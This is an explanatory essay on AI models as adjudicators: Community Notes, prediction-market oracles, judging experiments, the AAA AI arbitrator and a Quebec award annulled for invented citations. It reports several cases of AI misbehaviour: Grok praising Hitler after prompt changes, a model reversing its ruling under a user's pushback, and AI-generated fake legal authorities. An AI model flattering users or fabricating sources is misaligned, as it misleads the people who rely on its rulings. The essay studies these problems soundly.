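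Grok's owner, Elon Musk's company xAI, has given people some reason for distrust. In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without approval. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects, and xAI again blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt. In July, xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Grok soon began praising Hitler, and xAI apologized and removed the instructions.

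Users noticed these changes because the results were strange. A change that made Grok slightly less likely to treat one party's posts as true would be much harder to spot, and it would affect everyone who asked. If an AI's owner can alter it overnight without telling either side of a dispute, the two sides don't both have reason to accept it as an adjudicator.

### Letting AI draft and people decide

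X also has Community Notes, in which volunteers propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, so no single company or model decides what to tell readers. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI write notes too, with only people rating them. X began allowing this in September 2025.

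The scoring method treats each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = average + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

A computer finds the values that best fit all the ratings, and the note's score has to pass a threshold. Suppose the average rating is 0.5, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. If ninety right-leaning raters call a note helpful and ten left-leaning raters call it unhelpful, it has 90% approval, but its score is about zero because its slant explains every rating. If 80% of each side calls another note helpful, slant doesn't explain the ratings, so that note scores higher, at about 0.3, despite its lower approval.

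AI now writes much of what appears. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that the company's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes that X displayed in June 2026. The human stage is still a real filter, because raters approved notes on only about one in ten of the posts for which the AI submitted them. (Many of the others simply got too few ratings.)

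Miller and colleagues work for the company that runs X and built the AI writer, so an outside test is useful. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written about the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 100, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI's notes about 10 points higher than the human ones, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 1 point higher.

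Raters credited the AI's notes with good sources and unbiased language more often than the human notes. But among raters who had reservations about a note, nearly the same share called it incorrect, about 24% for the AI's notes and 23% for the human notes. They were also more likely to say that the AI's note wasn't needed, often because it had corrected a joke. The AI's advantage seems to come more from tone and sourcing than from making fewer mistakes.

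Raters judge whether a note is helpful, and the company trains one of its writing models on what they have found helpful before. This creates the same pressure to please that comes from training on human ratings. Having to please both sides makes partisan flattery less effective, but it doesn't protect against a mistake that both sides find plausible. Miller and colleagues cite some reassuring evidence from before AI began writing notes, a 2024 study that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate.

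Community Notes is also slow and covers few posts. Of the posts that people asked Grok about in Wack and Warren's sample, only 3.3% had a displayed note, and half of those notes appeared more than 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. X also displays only notes that call a post misleading, so Community Notes can't tell readers that a disputed post is true. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes defending posts in the sample, but none could appear, however highly people rated them.

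A proposed note can also spread before volunteers have finished rating it. Columbia Journalism Review describes one that wrongly accused the broadcaster MSNBC of using old footage of a protest. Somebody took a screenshot of the note, and the false claim spread.

### When money depends on the answer

In a prediction market, a typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Most outcomes are obvious, but the market needs some way to decide the rest. (In this business, the mechanism that reports the outcome is called an "oracle", even when it is a group of people.)

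Polymarket, one of the largest of these markets, uses a system called UMA. Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit. If nobody objects within a set period, from two hours to two days, the outcome stands. People object to about 1.5% of proposals. Objections can lead to a vote among holders of UMA's digital tokens. Holders with more tokens at stake have more votes, and those who vote for the losing answer forfeit some of their stake.

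*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a 2025 Polymarket market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit in public between 22 May and 30 June. Zelensky went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others said it wasn't one without a tie or properly matching pieces. Trading had passed $200 million, and people disputed both "yes" and "no" as proposed answers. UMA's token holders decided on "no". Some traders complained that a few large holders controlled the vote, and UMA's co-founder denied that anyone had manipulated it.

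Everyone could see the photographs, so the dispute was over what counted as a "suit". The market's rules did not define the word, so a model could only have added another opinion.

Wen and colleagues tested whether models could do the token holders' job. They gave five models 259 disputed markets that UMA had already resolved. The best, DeepSeek V3.1, matched UMA's outcome 89.6% of the time, and the worst matched it 71.4% of the time. The models could search the web. The researchers told them to ignore anything published after the decision but didn't block access to it, so some may have seen the result.

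Even without that problem, matching the vote wouldn't show that a model was right. A model that answered "no" about Zelensky's suit would count as correct because the token holders voted "no", regardless of what he was wearing. DeepSeek's answer differed from UMA's in 27 cases, and the study doesn't show which was wrong. Wen and colleagues also don't report how well a program that always answered "no" would have done. Their result shows that models can often predict how token holders will vote. Testing for truth would require outcomes established independently of the vote, such as official figures published later.

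### Three models and 1,189 questions

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, used questions from Kalshi, an American exchange whose own staff decide outcomes, usually from official sources that they name in advance. That is a firmer standard than a vote, though the "right" answer is still Kalshi's ruling. Three models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta read the same search results for 1,189 questions. Each answered yes or no and gave its confidence. (The paper calls OpenAI's model GPT-5 nano in its methods and GPT-4o in its results.)

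The best single model was right 82.4% of the time. A vote that gave more weight to confident answers was right 83.4% of the time, a gain of just 12 questions. If the models' mistakes had been independent, even a simple majority would have been right about 91% of the time. But the models shared many errors, partly because they all used the same pages. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77% of the time.

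Kota also let the models read one another's reasoning and change their answers. Accuracy was only 76.1%, which Kota blames on confident models talking others out of correct answers. The paper's counts don't support this explanation. Models changed from right to wrong 45 times and from wrong to right 43 times, a net loss of two answers, yet the group got 81 fewer questions right than a simple majority had without discussion.

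Most of the shortfall must have existed before the discussion began. When all three models agreed at the outset, they were right 80% of the time in the version with discussion and 88% in the version without it. Kota used separate prompts for the two versions, which may explain some of the difference. The experiment gives no reason to add a discussion, but it doesn't show that discussion lowered accuracy.

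Accuracy depended more on the subject of the question than on the voting method. Weighted voting gave the correct answer on 93% of sports questions, 79% of political questions and 58% of questions about companies.

### Deciding clear cases and referring the rest

The most useful result is that agreement and confidence together help identify which answers to trust. When the three models agreed and their average confidence was high, they were right on 551 of 563 questions (97.9%). When they agreed with less confidence, they were right 75% of the time. When they disagreed, the majority was right only 58% of the time, and confidence made almost no difference to accuracy.

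A market could therefore let the models decide the clear cases and send the rest to people. The table converts Kota's counts into results per 1,000 questions under a simple majority vote.

| What the models decide | Decided automatically | Sent to people | Wrong automatic decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 0 | 171 |
| Only unanimous answers | 823 | 177 | 96 |
| Only unanimous, high-confidence answers | 474 | 526 | 10 |

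The strictest rule saves people almost half the work and leaves about 10 wrong automatic decisions. The overall result also depends on how well people handle the other 526 questions. If they get 90% of them right, they make about 53 mistakes, for a total of 63, far fewer than the 171 the models would make alone. But these are the harder questions, so people may not do as well on them as they do in general.

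Accepting every unanimous answer would spare people another 349 questions but lead to 86 more wrong decisions, or about one mistake for every four questions saved. That might be reasonable for small bets among friends, but probably not for a market worth $200 million.

The figure of 10 is uncertain, partly because it rests on only 12 mistakes. Chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 6 to 17 per 1,000, and the range should be wider because many of the questions came in related pairs. Kota also set the dividing line for high confidence at the median for these same questions, so the rule might do worse on new ones.

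Agreement also can't reveal a mistake all the models make. One question was whether the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, had risen above 6,699.99 during a period that had already ended. It had, but the search results contained only old forecasts. All three models answered "no" because they treated the lack of any report as evidence that the index hadn't risen that high.

Kota required a yes or no answer. If a model could reply that the evidence is insufficient, such a question would go to a person or, better still, to a database of share prices. A market can also keep UMA's period for objections after an automatic decision, since anyone who has lost money unfairly has reason to object. It can also have people recheck a random sample of the automatic decisions, including unchallenged ones, to check whether the error rate is still low.

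Preventing disputes would be better than settling them, but models don't yet help much with that. Wen and colleagues asked four models to predict from a market's rules whether anyone would dispute its outcome. Half the markets in the test had ended in a dispute, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The best model was right 57% of the time. The people who write the rules still have to find ambiguous words like "suit" and define them before anyone bets.

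## Testing a model as a judge of legal disputes

Courts also have to decide what words like "suit" cover, and there is usually no list of correct rulings to grade a judge against. Testers can instead change details of a case and check whether the ruling changes when it should. Suppose a model hears the dispute over the late house extension and rules that the builder owes $2,400. The ruling should change if the tester deletes the clause about exceptional weather, but not if the tester makes the builder a volunteer firefighter or puts the client's argument first. If the model fails either test, the tester can conclude that it is a poor judge of this dispute without knowing what the builder really owes.

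Legal scholars had already used this method on human judges, so researchers can now give models the same cases and compare the results.

### A war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. The appeal closely follows a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's chief of staff, had supported a Bosnian Serb army that attacked Muslim civilians, and the tribunal convicted him of aiding its crimes. The question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he directed his help specifically at the crimes rather than at the war in general.

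Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges read an earlier ruling that required no such proof, which supported upholding the conviction, while others read one that required it, which supported overturning the conviction. The defendant, now fictional, was either a remorseful Croat who later helped lead a reconciliation commission or a Serb who had publicly mocked the tribunal. His character was meant to have no bearing on the legal question.

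Posner and Saran ran each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. Most of the figures follow from the differences between groups that the paper reports.

| Earlier ruling points to | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Overturning | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
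| Overturning | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

GPT-4o behaved more like the students than the judges. The earlier ruling affected its decisions, but the defendant's character made little difference. Lawyers call this *formalism*, which means deciding by legal rules and precedent alone. Legal realists hold that judges also respond to what they think is just or sensible, and the judges here did seem to go easier on the sympathetic defendant. The biggest gap is in the first row, where GPT-4o upheld his conviction 25 times out of 25 and the judges upheld it 40% of the time.

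That gap is based on few judges, since the reported differences imply that the 40% was four out of ten. Three of the 31 judges voted to overturn the conviction after giving reasons for upholding it, apparently by mistake. Only eight judges voted to overturn, six of them in this version, so at least one of these apparent mistakes was among those six. The judges were also more likely to uphold the sympathetic man's conviction when the earlier ruling favoured him than when it didn't, which neither theory predicts.

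GPT-4o also followed precedent only some of the time. When precedent favored overturning the conviction, GPT-4o still upheld it 38 times out of 50. Posner and Saran suspect that the model tends to side with the lower court because most appeals fail. When they asked it to assess the same trial ruling as a legal scholar, it disagreed with those convictions much more often.

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it that real judges take sympathy into account and that it should too, it mentioned the defendant's later good works and then dismissed them. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, it upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction every time and used moral and practical arguments to explain why the law was right. One explanation Posner and Saran offer is that models learn from what judges write, and judges don't write down motives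 such as sympathy. None of the judges in the experiment mentioned sympathy.

Posner and Saran repeated the experiment fourteen times, on GPT-4o at other settings and on six newer models. In twelve of these, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. A few of the newer models did respond to the defendant's character, though not always in his favour. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the cues because it read summaries of the longest documents. But the cues were in the agreed facts and the two sides' written arguments, which GPT-4o received in full.

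Posner and Saran lean towards thinking that GPT-4o was the worse judge, because it decided like the students and few people think students judge better than professionals. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner asked an audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" This argument is hasty, because students may lack a judge's experience and still be better at ignoring a defendant's charm.

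Posner and Saran themselves discuss a study of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee. Many judges also weighed other factors. A statistical model that considered only flight risk could have cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. Posner and Saran answer that judges who depart from a statute can spare the public an absurd or unpopular result. Departing from a statute can do harm or good, so whether formalism is a fault depends partly on how good the rule is.

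### A rule, a standard and a cap on damages

A war-crimes appeal is unusual work for a judge, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated another experiment, about a car accident. A woman is badly hurt while a friend is driving, and a court values her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. In the experiment, Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska has no cap. The accident happened in one of these states, both friends lived in the other, and the judge must decide which state's law applies.

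The answer depends on where the court sits. Wyoming courts follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann, who designed the experiment, took that to be the state where both friends lived. They also varied which friend was more sympathetic, which made eight versions.

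By Posner and Saran's measure, 61 US federal judges followed the law 52% of the time. GPT-5 followed it in all 200 runs, 25 for each version of the case. It doesn't seem to have memorized the answers from the published study. When Posner and Saran asked where the material came from, GPT-5 couldn't identify the source, and several times it wrongly credited the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

The next table breaks down the judges' results. It gives equal weight to the versions with a sympathetic plaintiff and a sympathetic defendant, so its average is higher than 52%.

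| Court | Law the judge was expected to apply | Judges who applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (fixed rule) | Nebraska, no cap | 88% |
| Wyoming (fixed rule) | Kansas, cap | 67% |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska, no cap | 64% |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas, cap | 26% |

In both courts, judges were less likely to follow the law when it led to the cap. They may have thought it unjust to give a disfigured woman a third of her damages, and South Dakota's standard gave them more discretion to avoid that.

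"Error" may be the wrong word for what the judges did. In the study, an error is any departure from Klerman and Spamann's reading of the law. But South Dakota's standard lists several connections for a judge to weigh, and the official commentary says only that a shared home state is "likely" to outweigh the others. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the hospital treatment all took place there, and Posner and Saran aren't sure that this was wrong.

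Wyoming's rule has one right answer, so it gives a fairer comparison. Under that rule, the judges averaged about 77% and GPT-5 scored 100%. This gap is smaller than the one in the headline figures but still large. The judges had only 50 minutes and no clerks, so they might do better in a real case.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, and four older models scored between 75% and 92%. GPT-4.1 scored 50%, close to the judges' score, because it always chose the state where the friends lived, which made it right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case. A Wyoming plaintiff who loses before a careless human judge may get a better one on appeal, but if GPT-4.1 decided both the case and the appeal, the plaintiff would lose twice for the same reason. Posner and Saran accept that running one model 200 times is more like asking one judge 200 times than asking 200 judges.

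### When the choice of model decides the case

GPT-5 got its perfect score by following the law, but whoever writes a model's instructions can tell it to do something else. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, across about 50,000 decisions on short invented cases in which legal rules conflicted with justice in the particular case. People balanced the two. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. Telling the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid.

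Suppose a tenant misses the deadline for renewing a lease by one day because of an emergency operation. A human judge might enforce the deadline, excuse the delay, or renew the lease and make the tenant pay the landlord's costs. Katz and Zamir's findings suggest that a model would probably rule for the landlord if told to apply the lease and for the tenant if told to be fair. One line of instructions, which the parties might never see, would decide the case. Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied much less than people's. Consistency is usually a virtue in a judge, but here it would mean that the same line decided every similar case.

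Different models can also reach opposite results from the same instructions. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports 158,388 decisions in which five models advised on whether to break a contract. In each case, someone who has made a promise gets a more profitable offer and could take it while fully compensating the other side. For example, a dairy that has promised its milk to one cheesemaker might get a much higher bid from another. Some legal thinkers see nothing wrong with accepting, because they regard a contract as a choice between doing what was agreed and paying compensation, while others regard it as a promise that a person ought to keep.

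GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9%. Every model correctly calculated the point at which a breach became worthwhile, about $2,001, so they seem to have differed in how much weight they gave a promise once breaking it pays.

Telling the models to act as the client's lawyer affected each one differently and didn't produce a common standard. Claude Opus 4.1 became more likely to recommend a breach, by 24.4 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro less likely, by 21.0 points, while GPT-5 stayed at 100%. A clause that fixed the damages in advance made the models recommend a breach more often, by 8.9 points on average. In earlier experiments, people reacted to such clauses in the same way.

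These were recommendations to one party, and a model that favours keeping promises when it advises someone might still apply contract law correctly when it rules. But many legal disputes depend on whether someone acted reasonably or in good faith, and the weight a model gives to promises could easily affect those rulings. Whoever picked the model might then be able to predict the winner before either side filed evidence.

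Rizner, who works for the legal software company Filevine, suggests that parties who expect to use AI name a "model of record" in the contract. This would stop either side from looking for a favourable model once a dispute has begun, but a company that has tested all the models could still propose the one that suits it.

### The order of the arguments and the skill of the advocate

A judge has to be open to persuasion without simply siding with the better speaker. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested models on 15 appeals that had divided the real judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models, acting as advocates, wrote arguments for both sides of every case. Another set of models, in 20 configurations, acted as judges. Each judge read one argument from each side, written by different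 advocates, and picked a winner.

The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each should win about half the time if the quality of the argument makes no difference. For two advocates who meet *n* times and win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of those cases, the measure is:

persuadability = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

If one advocate wins 75 cases out of 100, the judge's persuadability is (75 − 25) / 200, or 0.25. It is zero when the two advocates win equally often and 0.5 when one always wins.

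Every judge could be persuaded to some extent. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, the strongest won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. For the large commercial models, the range was about 66% to 79%.

A low figure isn't necessarily good, because the lowest came from GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning, which seems to have been bad at telling a strong argument from a weak one. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two sides, it changed its ruling in 58% of cases, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. When it was given only an argument against its own earlier decision, it reversed that decision 82% of the time.

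Swapping the order of the two sides changed between 11% and 58% of rulings, depending on the model. Eight of the models consistently favoured one position, either first or second. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate, 11%, which may not have been caused by order. With no arguments to read, it gave its usual answer 92% of the time, and a model with that level of consistency can give different answers in up to 15% of repeated pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time but changed 18% of its rulings after a swap, so order probably did affect it. Anyone using a model as a judge can run each case in both orders and send it to a person if the ruling changes.

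Showing the model both sides at once also gives some protection against sycophancy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision 55% of the time when a user argued for the other side in reply to its first decision, but only 11% of the time when it read the argument in a new conversation.

Stronger advocates may have deserved some of their wins, since a good advocate can raise a point the judge would have missed. To check this, Suttle and Lillis had two copies of the same model argue against each other and gave one a summary of the arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight pairings, though usually by a small margin, so legal content had some effect on the outcome.

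The model judges also seem to have responded to qualities that lawyers don't value. They consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates are a weak standard, though, because they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs. These results also don't show that models are easier to sway than human judges, who hear good and bad lawyers too, because there is no comparable figure for humans.

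A judge might also be biased toward arguments that resemble its own writing, which would be unfair if one party had used the same model to draft its case. Three of the four advocates also served as judges, which allows a rough check. GPT-5.1 was the most persuasive advocate overall. When it judged at medium reasoning effort, the strongest advocate beat the weakest about 72% of the time, compared with 73% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged. If GPT-5.1 had been strongly biased toward its own text, the 72% figure should have been noticeably higher.

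A proper test for favouritism would compare how the same advocates fare before different judges. If GPT-5.1's arguments beat Claude's 60% of the time before unrelated models but 75% of the time before GPT-5.1, the extra 15 percentage points would probably be favouritism. Parties who can't run such a test can at least choose a judge that neither of them used for drafting.

### Asking a model what a word means

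Some judges already consult models on narrower questions. *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, a case decided by a US appeals court in 2024, raised the question of whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Judge Kevin Newsom asked AI models what the word ordinarily means and described the experiment in a separate opinion, although the answer didn't affect the outcome. Later that year he compared several models' answers about the phrase "physically restrained". Kieffaber (2025) likens *Snell* to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov.

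*“Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Avery, 2026) reports that in England, Lord Justice Birss asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and put the summary in a judgment. Birss already knew the answer, so he could check it. Newsom and other speakers at an event described in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* agreed that models should not be the final arbiters of a dispute.

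The case for asking about ordinary meaning is that courts often give words their everyday sense, and a model has learned from far more everyday writing than any judge has read. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, raise two objections. One is that the answers are unreliable, because small changes to the question can reverse them. (Posner and Saran cite a separate study in which some older models were unstable on up to half of the legal disputes they were asked to decide, even when the wording stayed exactly the same.)

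The other objection is that a reliable answer might still measure the wrong thing. Grimmelmann and colleagues compare this to surveying people who buy breakfast cereal to find the temperature of the sun's surface. However large and careful the survey, it would only measure what those people believe. Similarly, a model's prediction of what text comes next may not match how the people who use a word understand it.

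The first problem is easy to test for and should shrink as models improve. In the car-accident case, GPT-5 gave the same ruling in every run of each version, and still followed the law every time when Posner and Saran changed the prompt. Testing for the second problem requires evidence about people. A researcher could ask a thousand policyholders and several models whether a trampoline is landscaping, then repeat this for a hundred disputed words. Posner and Saran mention one study of this kind, in which GPT's answers about whether things like bicycles and skateboards are "vehicles" matched people's reasonably well.

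If models turned out to predict the results of such surveys accurately, they would be a cheap substitute. But if 60% of people call a trampoline landscaping, a court would still have to decide whether 60% is enough, and whether the insurer and the customer meant "landscaping" in its everyday sense.

### Whether good rulings are enough

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) argues that if a model passed every one of these tests, courts should be willing to accept it as a judge, because the quality of the rulings matters and not how the judge arrives at them. Volokh proposes a contest in which a program and about ten ordinary judges work on the same cases, and a panel of experts rates the results without knowing who wrote which. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average judge. It would also need protection against hacking and against lawyers who discover phrases that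 make it malfunction.

The experts would rate legal opinions for persuasiveness. Volokh imagines a program that writes the best argument it can for each possible result, then chooses the result with the most persuasive argument.

Comparing a program with the average judge is sensible, since the judge who would otherwise decide the case also makes mistakes. Persuasiveness is a less convincing standard, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that listeners were poor at spotting a persuader's false claims. Legal experts with time to read should do better, but if they agree as little as the two law graduates did, the result might reflect the panel's taste.

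Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues against AI judges in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, even if their opinions matched a good human judge's word for word. The paper describes an imaginary "syntax monster" that predicts exactly what a judge would write from patterns in earlier texts. If the monster orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings and Tom asks why, the only true answer is that certain patterns of words tend to follow others, so Tom could reasonably laugh and walk away.

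The same monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, because a forecast only has to be accurate. A legal ruling also has to rest on reasons that could justify it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that AI systems work by correlation, so their rulings can't rest on such reasons, however much the systems improve.

Volokh argues that a program needs to give good reasons for its ruling but needn't claim that those reasons led to it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that many cases have no right answer beforehand, so a ruling in such a case is right partly because a proper process produced it. Reasons added afterwards can't supply that process. A human judge could reconsider each case from the beginning, but then the AI's ruling would be redundant.

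The war-crimes experiment poses a problem for this argument because sympathy seems to have influenced some of the human judges, and none of them mentioned it. Their written reasons may not have been the real basis for their decisions either. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says we can only suspect this of a human judge but know it of an AI. But knowing that a system works by correlation doesn't tell us what its rulings depend on, and an experiment can. In the car-accident case, GPT-5's ruling changed whenever the governing law or the place of the accident required it, and stayed the same whichever party was more sympathetic. This is better evidence that the legal grounds determined the result than anything GPT-5 wrote in its opinions.

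Ebrahimi Afrouzi's point about process is harder to answer. In the South Dakota cases, a judge could defend applying either state's law, so no test could have shown which ruling was right. Posner's experiments are the best evidence that AI judges are consistent, but he would still want a person to decide such a close call, "so we can argue about it".

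## Putting AI into an arbitration procedure

In arbitration, the parties agree to take a dispute to a private decision-maker, often one they choose. The arbitrator's ruling, called an *award*, binds them. Courts will enforce an award but seldom correct it. In Quebec, for example, a court can't annul one merely because the arbitrator got the law wrong. If AI introduces a mistake into an award, the losing party may have no way to appeal, so someone has to catch the mistake before the arbitrator signs.

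### How the AI arbitrator works

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit founded in 1926, opened its AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025. At first it took only two-party construction disputes that could be decided on documents, without live witnesses (AAA, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The developers trained it on more than 1,500 of the AAA's construction awards (Bloomberg Law, *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool*, 2025) and refined it with examples labelled by experts.

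Suppose the builder and client who disagreed about the late house extension both agree to use it. If either refuses, they get an ordinary arbitration instead. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* sets out what happens next:

1. Each party submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarizes them, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
2. The AI writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and the key issues. Both parties can comment on it, and the human arbitrator sees their comments.
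3. The AI summarizes the key issues for the arbitrator, who can edit them. It then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can give feedback.
4. The AI drafts an award that cites the documents in the case. The arbitrator revises it if necessary, signs it and issues it.

The parties are well placed to catch mistakes in the first two steps. If the AI overlooks the builder's site diary, the builder will probably notice. But the parties never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award. If the AI doesn't account for the late roof tiles when it calculates how much delay the rain caused, only the arbitrator can catch the error.

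### Claimed savings and actual cases

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) claims that, in "early testing", the system cut costs by 35% to 45% and time by 20% to 25% compared with ordinary documents-only arbitration (*2025 Annual Report*, 2026). The AAA had already given the same range for time, and "35% or greater" for cost, in October 2025 (*Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*). The system hadn't opened yet, so the figures can't have come from cases it had decided.

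They also don't match another AAA estimate, that cases would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75 (Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026)). That would be a 40% to 50% cut, about twice as large.

Few people seem to have used the system. It had one case on its docket in February 2026, according to The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges*. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that it had not produced an award as of March, partly because both sides have to consent. For comparison, businesses filed 11,983 disputes against one another with the AAA in 2025. The AAA has since opened the system to documents-only commercial disputes between two parties, but its page on the system doesn't give how many cases have been decided.

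Slow uptake is not surprising. Once a dispute has begun, the party holding the money may prefer a slower procedure. Parties can instead consent in advance in their contracts, but most new contracts won't lead to a dispute for years, if ever.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) tested the AI on completed cases before launch and aims for it to do as well as human arbitrators, according to its presentation *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026). The target is reasonable, but the presentation gives no results. Matching an old decision wouldn't show that the AI was right, as with the disputed prediction markets.

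In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched the Resolution Simulator, which applies the same reasoning to one party's submissions and produces a non-binding decision. A builder who loses in the simulator may decide to settle, which would save both sides money. But a party could also keep rewording its claim until it wins in the simulator. Since skilled advocacy can sway model judges, this could favour whichever side practises more.

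### An award based on invented authorities

A Canadian case shows what can go wrong when an arbitrator uses AI without the parties' agreement. The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) concerned Osman, a company that provides residential care for adults in Montreal. Osman signed agreements with the local health authority in August 2019 but didn't receive its first client until July 2022. It claimed about C$1.2 million for keeping beds available in the meantime.

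The authority refused to pay in 2021. Under the agreements, Osman or its association, ARIHQ, had 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement, but ARIHQ didn't send one until August 2024. The parties chose an arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, from a list of ten. After a half-day hearing, he dismissed the claim in August 2025 because the notice was late.

Osman and ARIHQ asked the court to annul the award on two grounds. They first argued that it was contrary to public policy, because Quebec law gives people three years to sue for breach of contract and forbids them to agree on a different period. The court rejected this argument because an arbitrator's legal error isn't enough to annul an award. The result itself would have to conflict with public policy, and this one didn't. The 90 days was a deadline for giving notice of a disagreement, not for suing, and Quebec's Court of Appeal had already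 upheld a similar requirement in a construction case.

They succeeded with their second argument, that the arbitrator hadn't followed the agreed procedure because he had delegated part of the decision to AI. In his analysis, he cited three court decisions, an academic article and an arbitration award, none of which existed. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, he also cited a real labour tribunal decision that didn't support his point. He cited no other authorities for his own reasoning. The court concluded that he had probably handed his decision-making over to AI and failed to check the result. It annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

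Jeanniot may well have been right about the deadline. The Court of Appeal's decision supported the same conclusion, and if he had found and cited it, the award would probably have stood. But the parties had chosen him to consider the question, and the court thought a proper check of the authorities might have led him to reconsider. The court had also heard that another arbitrator had decided the same issue differently.

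The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI. It saw nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable tool, and noted that lawyers use AI to summarize documents, research the law and improve their wording. Even an award with invented citations might stand if the AI played a minor part or the point was less important. Arbitrators can still use clerks and research assistants, as long as the arbitrator remains responsible for the reasons.

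This appears to be the first time a court has set aside an AI-drafted award, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*. Courts elsewhere may follow the decision, because the Quebec rule closely resembles one in the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing foreign awards.

American courts may be less receptive to such challenges. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a man accused his arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the case, but a federal court dismissed his petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. The law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that he doubted an invented citation alone would be enough to overturn an award under US federal law.

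### If the citations had been real

Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI without obvious signs such as invented cases. The Quebec court inferred delegation from the false citations. An arbitrator could have a model write the whole award, run the citations through a checker and sign it without thinking about the dispute. The AAA already gives its arbitrators a tool that checks citations, which should make awards more accurate but would also remove the kind of evidence that exposed Jeanniot.

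The losing party can't simply ask to see how the arbitrator reached the decision, because arbitrators have a duty to keep their deliberations secret. But the organization running the arbitration can keep every draft and record what the arbitrator changed. The AAA reviews its arbitrators' edits, but an absence of edits may mean either that the draft was good or that the arbitrator didn't read it.

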